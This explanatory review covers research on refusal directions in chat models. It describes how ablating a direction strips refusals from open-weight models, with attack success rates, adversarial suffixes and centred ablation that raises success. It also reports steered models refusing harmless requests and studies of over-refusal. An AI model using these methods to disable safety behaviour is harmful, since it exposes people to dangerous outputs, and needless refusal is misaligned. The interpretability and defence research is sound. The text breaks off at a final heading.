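# Finding safety-relevant directions in language models: extraction, ablation tests and defence against attack

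## Activations, directions and the three steps of the method

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these numbers while it runs, or change them and see how its output changes. AI safety researchers use this access to look for *directions*, which are lines through the space of possible activations along which a model may represent a single property, such as the harmfulness of a request or the falsehood of a statement. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports a separate direction for each of thirteen chat models. Removing that direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests.

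The method has three steps. First, researchers extract a direction by comparing activations from two groups of texts that differ in the property of interest. Next, they test the direction by removing it from the activations, or adding more of it, while the model answers. Finally, they treat the removal as an attack and test whether training can make the behaviour survive it. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next, so it matters which steps a study carried out.

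### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then a small neural network, the MLP, works on each vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. With xᵢ for the vector of the token at position i, and leaving out some rescaling, one layer amounts to

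yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

Each token has a running vector, called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

A layer and a token position identify each activation. Because attention only runs backwards, the vector at a given token can hold information about that token and the ones before it, but not about later tokens. In a chat model, the software wraps each user message in a *chat template*, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. Arditi and colleagues took their activations from the markers after the user's message, where the vectors can hold information about the whole request and the reply has not started.

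### Why a concept might lie along a direction

The idea goes back to word embeddings, which give every word one fixed vector. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", suggesting that a consistent direction in the space corresponds to gender. The linear representation hypothesis makes the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues put it in its current form in 2022. If the hypothesis holds for a concept, the component of the activation along the right direction is a single number that tracks how strongly the concept is present.

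Researchers dispute how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, language models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, but showing that one feature is a direction is little evidence that another is. The survey's best illustration is a small model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. A linear probe, which is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the activations, distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers probed instead for "my disc" against "your disc", because the model represented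 the board linearly in those terms rather than by colour.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. They also point out that the main theoretical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, while most steering experiments intervene in middle layers. The case for linearity in those layers rests on experiments, and the directions do not fit the hypothesis neatly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can change from layer to layer and that two directions are rarely exactly perpendicular, so a change along one also affects the other.

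### From word pairs to chat models

Contrastive extraction is older than chat models. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took ten word pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted the vectors within each pair, and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. Ten random vectors showed no such concentration. They then removed the component along that direction from words that ought to be gender-neutral, an early form of ablation. Elazar and colleagues (2021) applied a similar test to language models, removing the information a probe had found and measuring whether performance suffered. The other parts of the method appeared in 2023. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL with the difference between one pair of prompts, and Li and colleagues made a model more truthful by shifting some of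 its activations along the line between the averages for true and false answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, set out a general programme with two parts, reading and control. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, extracted truth directions from simple factual statements. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce the noise from any one pair, and steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

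### The formulas, with an example

The starting point is a *contrast set*: one group of texts with the property and a neutral group without it. Record one activation per text, always at the same layer and position, and call the average of the first group p and the average of the neutral group n. The *difference-in-means* is

r = p − n

Dividing r by its length gives the direction, a vector u = r / ‖r‖ of length one. The component of an activation x along this direction is the dot product u·x.

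- Activation addition, or steering: x′ = x + αr
- Directional ablation: x′ = x − (u·x)u
- Mean-reset ablation: x′ = x − (u·x)u + (u·n)u

The number α sets the strength of the addition, and a negative α weakens the behaviour. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, so differences between prompts remain. Both kinds of ablation remove those differences along u by giving every activation the same component in that direction, either zero or the neutral average depending on the kind of ablation.

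Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands. The activations average (4, 1, 2) for texts with the property and (1, 1, −2) for neutral texts. The difference r is (3, 0, 4) and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so dividing r by its length gives u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The middle coordinate of u is 0 because the two averages are equal there. A new activation, (5, 2, 0), has component 0.6 × 5 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 along u. The average component is 4 for texts with the property and −1 for neutral texts, so the new activation is much closer along u to the texts with the property.

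| Intervention on (5, 2, 0) | Result | Component along u |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 2, 0) | 3 |
| Activation addition, α = 1 | (8, 2, 4) | 8 |
| Directional ablation | (3.2, 2, −2.4) | 0 |
| Mean-reset ablation | (2.6, 2, −3.2) | −1 |

Directional ablation subtracts 3u, or (1.8, 0, 2.4), which brings the component along u to zero. The neutral texts average −1 along u, so the ablated activation is still a fifth of the way from the neutral average to the other average. Mean-reset ablation subtracts one further u, which brings the component to the neutral average.

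The gap is small in this example but can be large in a real model. When it is large, zeroing the component moves the activation to a point that no ordinary text would produce. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) introduced the correction for this reason in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*. They argue that the origin of the space need not mean "property absent", since typical activations often lie far from it. On one RWKV model, a type of recurrent network, plain directional ablation produced strings of digits and word fragments, while the corrected version produced coherent text.

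### Readable and controllable

Extraction alone shows only that a direction correlates with a property. If the direction also sorts texts that were not used to compute it, the property is *readable*. A common measure of this is *separability*, the distance between the two groups of texts along the direction relative to their spread.

Difference-in-means picks up everything that distinguishes the two groups in the contrast set, so what can be read from a direction depends on how that set is built. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which may also differ in length, style or topic. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested how much this matters for *abstention*, a model's declining to answer. They built matched pairs in which only the critical phrase changes, such as a question about the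 author of *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about a novel that does not exist. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, directions from 64 such pairs changed the rate of abstention more than directions from unmatched collections did. This was true for ambiguous questions, unanswerable questions and harmful requests. However, matching cannot remove every unwanted feature from a direction. Models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction from a finite contrast set may therefore carry traces of other features that tended to occur alongside the target.

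A property is *controllable* if changing the direction changes the behaviour, and many readable properties are not controllable. Zou and colleagues cautioned that what works for reading may not work for control. Walsh and Barkett (2026) give an example in *Representation Without Control*, based on a finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled. From 756 matched pairs of prompts, they extracted a direction in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, that distinguished the two situations, even on new prompts written by a different model. They then added the direction at several strengths while Gemma chose wagers and risk levels. The median change was zero throughout. The average wager rose slightly whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "on paper", which would be unlikely if the direction controlled risk-taking.

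*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between how far apart the groups' activations were and how well steering worked.

How a direction is computed also affects how well it can change a model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark compared difference-in-means with logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe. Both methods separated true statements from false ones about equally well. Marks and Tegmark then shifted the activations of false statements towards "true" and scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. With directions computed from statements about cities, difference-in-means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The paper's explanation is that logistic regression looks for the line that best separates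 the two classes, so its direction tilts away from the concept's own when that reduces interference from an overlapping feature. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the size of the advantage varies between models.

### What removal, addition and attack can show

Ablation tests whether a direction is *necessary* for a behaviour. If the behaviour disappears and the model still writes sensible text, the behaviour depended on the component that was removed. If the text becomes incoherent, the test is invalid, because a behaviour such as refusing a request could have disappeared simply because the model can no longer form sentences. If the behaviour continues, the model may also represent the property along another direction.

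Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used removal to test whether the information a probe detects also affects the model's answers. They studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer falsely. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into thousands of small features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13 and 27% of the True/False answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The text stayed coherent throughout. The probe was accurate, but much of what it relied on had little effect on the model's answers.

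Addition tests whether a direction is *sufficient*, that is, whether adding more of it brings out behaviour that would not otherwise occur. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) pairs the two tests in this way, and Arditi and colleagues call the refusal direction "necessary and sufficient" on the same grounds. Zou and colleagues propose a stricter test of sufficiency, which is to remove the property completely, then restore only the direction and see whether the behaviour recovers, much as geneticists knock out a gene and restore it. Simple addition leaves the rest of the model's machinery in place, and that machinery may help produce the behaviour.

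Neither test establishes what a direction means. Marks and Tegmark also extracted a direction from text that was neither true nor false and differed only in how predictable its last word was. When they added it to false statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.70, almost as high as the direction from the city statements. This is probably because the true sentences in their test were also the predictable ones. Arditi and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and that it may represent harm, danger or something with no simple name.

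Attack and defence test whether the behaviour depends on that direction alone. In an *ablation attack*, also called abliteration, someone removes the refusal direction from a model whose weights are public. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model then answers. A high rate means that nothing else in the model was sustaining the refusals. If a developer then trains the model to keep refusing without the direction and the rate falls, either something else in the model now sustains refusal or the training has hidden the direction from the extraction method. Repeating the extraction on the defended model can help to tell which.

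### Random directions as a control

Adding any large enough vector to the activations will change what a model writes, and some of those changes will look like the effect under study. Researchers therefore usually repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same length. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the extracted one (with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 0.016), so it shifts the activations by the same amount but moves them very little along the extracted direction. Itai and colleagues ran this check on abstention and found that random vectors had no systematic effect.

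A random direction is a weak control for ablation. An activation has only a tiny component along a random direction, so deleting that component should have little effect on the model. Better controls match the size of the disturbance as well as the length of the vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used three sets of controls for addition, across four models and seven behaviours: random vectors of equal length; directions computed from the real contrast data with the labels shuffled, which keeps the texts but destroys the contrast; and directions scaled to disturb the model's unrelated output as much as the real direction did. The extracted directions changed the targeted behaviour substantially more than any of the controls. Such a result shows that a direction is related to the behaviour, but not whether other directions would have the same effect.

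## The refusal direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open chat models from five families: Qwen from Alibaba, Yi from 01.AI, Gemma from Google, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta. The models range from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Qwen and Yi learned to refuse from example replies, while Gemma and Llama learned through preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the replies that raters prefer. A result that holds in all thirteen models is therefore unlikely to be specific to one training method.

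The researchers first searched for the individual attention heads and neurons that produce refusals, as described in their earlier post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024). They found the rough outline of a circuit but gained little insight from it. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful requests activate one internal feature and that the model refuses when this feature is present. If so, removing the feature should stop refusals on every topic, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

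### Selecting one vector per model

The contrast set for each model had 128 harmful requests from public safety datasets and 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. Another 32 of each kind were used for validation, and none of these requests appeared in the later tests. Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means at every layer for every template marker after the user's message, so a model with 32 layers and five such markers gives 160 candidate vectors.

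Testing 160 candidates on 64 validation requests would take more than 10,000 replies per model. The researchers avoided this with a shortcut. Chat models open most refusals with the same few phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so the probabilities for the first token already indicate whether a refusal is coming. If P is the total probability of the model's usual refusal openers, the score is

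refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is zero when P, the probability of a refusal opener, is 0.5, about 2.2 when P is 0.9, and about −4.6 when P is 0.01. Computing it takes one pass through the model, without generating any text.

The chosen direction was the qualifying candidate whose ablation gave the lowest average metric on the harmful validation requests. A candidate qualified only if adding it raised the average metric above zero on harmless requests and ablating it left the next-token probabilities on those requests almost unchanged. Candidates from the last fifth of the layers were excluded because a vector so close to the output may encode only the word "I". Ablating such a vector would stop the model from writing that word without affecting any earlier computation that leads to refusal.

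Some of the chosen vectors met the selection criteria by a wider margin than others. Adding the chosen vector brought the average metric on harmless requests to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B but only to 0.1 in Llama 3 70B. The later tests are also slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because the procedure selects for both of the effects they measure. The earlier post has better evidence on this point, because the researchers selected vectors only for the effect of removing them, and adding the same vectors still caused refusals.

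### Removing and adding the direction

The removal test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose ten categories include fraud, harassment and malware. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token, so that no later layer could restore it. Refusals dropped and unsafe answers appeared across the thirteen models. In Llama 3 8B, replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and replies that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%.

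The study reports both scores because each can mislead. After ablation, Gemma 7B answered a request for bomb-making instructions with what amounts to a recipe for a bath bomb. The response was harmless even though it contained no refusal phrase. On another request, Qwen 72B opened with a stock refusal and then gave harmful advice.

For the addition test, the researchers added the vector while the models answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. It also refused to list some verbs because doing so would be "illegal and unethical".

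Llama 3 8B could still write its stock refusal phrases after ablation, although it no longer used them to turn down requests. When the researchers asked the ablated model to repeat a refusal sentence word for word, it did so. This counters the possible objection that ablation merely stops the model from writing those phrases.

### Side effects

Arditi and colleagues also built the ablation into the models' weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating while the model runs, and tested the edited models on standard benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, ARC tests school science, GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the change in percentage points for the largest model of each family.

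| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Qwen 7B fared worst on tests of ordinary skills, losing 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU. Only on TruthfulQA did all thirteen models lose accuracy, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a correct answer involves pushing back against the user. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version offered reasons for the secrecy. Removing the direction therefore seems to weaken a broader tendency to object, which includes refusing.

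When asked which of several requests it should reject, the edited Llama 3 8B picked the same harmful ones as the original model, but its reasons no longer made sense. For example, its stated reason for rejecting a question about making a petrol bomb was that the question was factual and did not call for a creative response.

Subtracting the vector stops refusals about as well as ablation, but it does more damage to the model's other behaviour. One measure of this damage is loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Before any change, Llama 3 8B had a loss of 0.195 on its own replies to harmless instructions. On those same replies, ablation raised the loss to 0.213 and subtraction raised it to 0.441. Activations on harmless instructions already have low values along the direction, so subtraction pushes them beyond their normal range, while ablation moves them much less.

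### Refusals that survive removal

Arditi and colleagues' results on a second benchmark, HarmBench, complicate their claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. They gave edited Qwen and Llama 2 models 159 harmful requests from the benchmark, with and without each model's default *system prompt*, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The table shows the attack success rate.

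| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With its system prompt in place, Llama 2 70B gave almost no harmful answers even after the refusal direction was removed. Llama 2 seems to follow system prompts more closely than Qwen does, whatever they contain. Llama 2's prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But giving Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models lowered the attack success rate only from 79% to 76% in the 7B model and from 84% to 78% in the 14B. Across twelve different system prompts, the attack success rate averaged 30% for Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of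 23 points, and 77% for Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 6 points.

An explicit safety instruction may work through the model's general ability to follow instructions, which ablation leaves intact. The templates used to extract the direction contained no system prompt, so the vector was unlikely to capture this mechanism. The attack success rate also does not distinguish an open refusal from a harmless reply. The safer claim is that these models need the direction to refuse when the prompt contains no safety instruction.

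Later work has found other limits. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) removed varying amounts of a refusal direction and compared refusals in conversation with refusals to act through software tools. The tool refusals stopped when less of the direction was removed, while conversational refusals often persisted throughout the usable range. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reproduced the 2024 result in OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Ablation cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero and left its moral judgements almost unchanged. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it replies, the written reasoning could push the decision towards or away from refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts several refusal directions. It uses ablation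 and addition only to test whether a direction is relevant, and does not claim that the direction mediates refusal.

### What the direction might represent

An *adversarial suffix* is a string of apparently meaningless text that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes a chat model answer it. Arditi and colleagues studied how one such suffix affected activations along the refusal direction in one model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like activations from harmless requests.

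The researchers traced part of the effect to the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the text of the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the direction shrank. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the researchers found few suffixes that worked on many requests or carried over between models, and they do not claim that other suffixes work the same way.

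Zou and colleagues had found that a model's representation of harmfulness changes little when someone appends such a suffix. The two results are consistent if models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it, and later studies did find a separate harmfulness direction. The 2024 contrast set could not be used to separate the two properties because the models refused its harmful requests and answered its harmless ones. The difference in means therefore combines both.

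The same ambiguity appears in base models, which have not yet been trained to hold a conversation or to refuse. Arditi and colleagues ran four of them and compared their activations with the refusal direction of the matching chat model. Activations on harmful requests lined up with the direction and those on harmless requests did not, much as in the chat models. Since base models do not refuse, the direction must represent something else in them, perhaps the harmfulness of the request. Reblitz-Richardson instead extracted a new direction from the OLMo-3 base model. Its cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155, about twice the level expected by chance, so most of that model's refusal direction came from later training.

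The 2024 paper does not settle what the refusal direction means. It describes itself as "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to extract such a direction, and says the result may not hold in larger or proprietary models.

### Why setting a component to zero can mislead

Marshall and colleagues, who introduced mean-reset ablation, call their account of refusal *affine* because they measure the component from the average activation on harmless requests rather than from zero. Their full method applies mean-reset ablation and then adds a chosen multiple α of the difference-in-means. The component sits at the harmless average when α = 0 and at the harmful average when α = 1.

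In the earlier example with three-number activations, the neutral texts averaged −1 along the direction, the texts with the property averaged 4, and the difference-in-means vector had length 5. Adding 5 after resetting the component to −1 gives 4, the average for texts with the property, while adding 5 after resetting it to zero gives 5, which is too high.

Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten models. In Llama 3 8B, the value of α largely determined whether the model refused, whatever the request. Activation addition alone did not achieve this, because it preserves the gap between harmful and harmless requests. Control was imperfect and worked best with α slightly below zero or slightly above one, which suggests that the vector captures refusal only approximately or that ablation does not remove all of the information.

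Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, worked out how the choice of zero causes trouble at one particular point, after the last layer. There the model rescales the activation h to a standard length and multiplies it by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring token comes next. Apart from a positive factor that does not affect the ranking, ablating a direction u changes the scores as follows:

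new scores = old scores − √d · cos(h, u) · f

Here d is the number of dimensions in the activation, and f is a fixed list with one number per token. For a refusal direction, f is large for opening tokens such as "I" and "Sorry", so ablation makes them less likely. The cosine of the angle between h and u determines how strong the effect is. For the intervention to be selective, this cosine should be large on harmful requests and close to zero on harmless ones.

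The cosine measures the angle from zero, but last-layer activations cluster around a shared average far from zero. If u points partly towards that average, even harmless requests have a sizeable cosine with u. In Llama 3.2 3B, the mean cosine was −0.28 for harmless requests and 0.32 for harmful ones, so ablation disturbed both about equally. After ablation, the model still began 86% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and a researcher could easily have concluded that the direction hardly mattered.

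Dang and Ngo's *centred ablation* removes the shared part from the direction before ablating it. The mean cosines became 0.00 and 0.58, and the share of replies opening with a refusal fell to 19%. The correction had the largest effect in models whose direction overlapped strongly with the shared average. In four models with little overlap, it changed the attack success rate and the harmless answers by no more than about five points each.

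Ablation failed in another way on Gemma 2 9B. Plain ablation reduced half of the model's replies to repetition, such as the word "Here" repeated many times. Dang and Ngo gave 120 of these broken replies to two widely used safety classifiers. One classified 98% of them as harmful and the other 2%, so the attack's measured success could depend almost entirely on the choice of classifier. Centred ablation cut the share of broken replies to 1%, but the attack success rate stayed at about 14%. Many replies now began cooperatively and then steered away from the harmful content. No single direction that Dang and Ngo tried removed this later stage of refusal.

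At the last layer, mean-reset ablation also prevents the breakdown, but in the three models with the most overlap it substantially rewrote 39 to 46 more of every hundred harmless answers than centred ablation did. Multiple-choice tests did not detect these kinds of changes. Plain ablation rewrote 88% of Gemma 2 2B's harmless answers but moved its MMLU score by only 0.7 points. A judge model rated most rewrites in the study as no worse than the originals. Still, a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that an intervention has left ordinary replies unchanged. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last layers, so these figures do not transfer directly to their results.

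Dang and Ngo's comparison of directions included one from linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for finding the line that best separates two groups. Of the directions they compared, it was the best at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones but the least effective to remove. In Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate was 12% with no intervention and 13% after removing a random direction. Removing the discriminant direction raised it to 24%, while removing the difference-in-means raised it to 51%. The discriminant direction mostly affected the scores of tokens unrelated to refusal. Marks and Tegmark's comparison of probes had a similar result, and both are evidence against choosing a direction for ablation by how well it classifies.

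### Why refusal was an easy case

Refusal suits this method unusually well, mainly because models refuse in stock phrases, whereas lies and flattery have no standard opening. Arditi and colleagues could therefore compare every candidate vector by looking at a few token probabilities. Newer models still use stock phrases. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) counted first tokens in replies to questions about biological, chemical and computer security hazards. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the other replies, which most often began with "The" or "To". The same was true of "I" and "As" in Qwen3 8B.

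Researchers still use this shortcut, with more safeguards. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) scores refusal by comparing eight tokens such as "Sorry" and "cannot" with eight such as "Sure" and "Here". It repeats the measurement with sixteen sets of control tokens to check that a model component promotes refusal words in particular, rather than having a large effect on all tokens.

A direction found near the output may represent the wording of a refusal rather than the decision to refuse. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, trained a probe on Qwen3 1.7B to detect when the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, and then checked which tokens the probe's direction promotes. The top ten were all versions of the word "as", which starts a typical hedging reply. The direction therefore largely represented a commitment to that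 opening word rather than the model's knowledge of its own limits. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers to try to rule out this error.

Refusal is also easier to change because a model largely settles whether to refuse at the start of its reply, so an intervention has to alter only a few tokens. Dang and Ngo applied the same last-layer method to four emotions in stories, where the emotion is spread over the whole text. At normal strength, ablation changed the judged emotion by an average of 2.9 percentage points. At three times the strength, centred ablation removed 60% of the emotional vocabulary but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points, and it rewrote more than half of the model's answers to unrelated questions. When the model could no longer write angry dialogue, the anger appeared in the narration instead.

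### Choosing a vector without stock phrases

A score based on opening words can miss an unusually worded refusal, such as "Here's why I cannot help", or mistake "I can do that" for a refusal because it begins like one. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compares activations instead, starting from the same kind of difference-in-means candidates. It ablates each candidate on harmful requests and measures how closely the resulting activations resemble those from ordinary harmless requests. It also adds the candidate on harmless requests and measures the resemblance to activations from ordinary harmful ones. It then selects the candidate with the highest total cosine similarity, computed over only the tenth of the layers in which harmful and harmless activations differ most.

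Some candidate directions taken from the final token before the reply scored well on activation similarity but did not affect refusal, apparently because they disturb the nearby activations that the method measures. Siu and colleagues added a filter to exclude these candidates. They also kept two of the 2024 safeguards, the ban on late layers and the limit on changes to harmless replies, so the method still relies on hand-made rules even though it does not use stock phrases.

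Siu and colleagues compared the two selection procedures on eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. With plain ablation, both procedures found a vector in seven of the models and chose layers at most one apart in each. This agreement suggests that the opening-word score measured something real inside these models. In the eighth model, Gemma 2 27B, no candidate met the 2024 conditions. COSMIC returned a vector, but ablating it produced no harmful answers. With mean-reset ablation, COSMIC chose a different vector, and the attack success rate reached 53%.

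COSMIC's advantage is clearest when a model's words don't show whether a request is harmful. Siu and colleagues used a system prompt to make six models answer every request, harmful or not, with the same refusal, so a score based on opening words could not tell the two kinds of request apart. When they used this prompt only during validation, COSMIC chose vectors that worked almost as well as before. Results were less consistent when they also used it on the training requests, from which the candidate vectors are computed. This extension lowered the attack success rate under plain ablation from 89% to 17% in Qwen2.5 72B but raised it from 63% to 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. If a model refuses harmful and harmless requests alike, the difference between their average activations should mainly reflect harmfulness. Removing that difference stopped most refusals in the Llama model but not in the Qwen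 model, so the link between harmfulness and refusal may differ between models.

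## Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones. These mistakes can show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal, but the 2024 contrast set contained none. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) also collected such mistakes and found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions.

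### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template that follows it. Both tokens can hold information about the whole request. The researchers had noticed that refusal depends heavily on the template tokens, which suggested that part of the decision forms there.

They formed two reference clusters at each position, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to.

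| Request | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

Activations group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's behaviour at the end of the template. When the model wrongly refuses a harmless request, the activations therefore resemble those of other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and those of other refused requests a few tokens later. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also covers neighbouring tokens, but the last instruction token was the only one where both refused harmless requests and accepted harmful requests grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

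Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the requests might instead group this way at the template token because the model misjudges them. In that case, the activations there would still represent harmfulness, but wrongly.

Other studies of wrongly refused requests mostly agree with the first reading. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the activations of these requests are mixed with those of requests the model answers. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe for harmfulness and ran it on XSTest, a benchmark that includes safe questions with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a Python process. On a scale where 1 means harmful, the probe's average score was 0.21 for the safe questions and 0.49 for the unsafe ones. Kwon concludes that refusal mainly follows harmfulness and that alarming wording is a smaller, separate cause. However, the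 probe was sensitive to phrasing. It gave 0.97 to harmful requests worded like those in its training data, about twice its score for XSTest's unsafe questions.

Kwon's probe detected harmfulness at the last token of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. The choice of token position changes which property dominates the difference between two groups of activations, but it does not isolate that property.

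### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a *harmfulness direction* as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, but adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse them. A model that refuses whatever it judges harmful would also refuse if its harmfulness signal were strengthened, so the usual addition test cannot distinguish the two directions.

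The researchers needed a task in which harmfulness and refusal call for different words. They put each request into a question: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A direction that carries harmfulness should push the answer towards "Certainly". A direction that carries refusal should push it towards "No", even for a dangerous request. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcome with two requests:

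| Request | Original answer | Intervention | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

The harmfulness direction normally causes refusals, but here it produced a word of agreement, so it cannot have worked just by making refusal words more likely. For the refusal direction, the bomb example is stronger evidence than the cake example. If that direction represented harmfulness, adding it could only have confirmed the answer "Certainly" in the bomb example. The answer about the cake stayed at "No", but a vector with no effect would also have left it there.

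However, "no" is an ordinary answer to this question, and a model that gives it has not declined to reply. The experiment therefore does not show whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline or a tendency towards negative words. Zhao and colleagues lean towards the shallower interpretation, that the direction directly triggers tokens that express refusal. They also describe the result as a general tendency with exceptions.

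Reblitz-Richardson later tried to repeat the experiment, with mixed results. Adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it flipped 23% at first, but in a second run, which used vectors of matched length and a random direction as a control, it flipped none and pushed answers slightly towards "safe". The replication therefore provides causal evidence for only one model, Qwen2.5 14B.

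### Naming a direction

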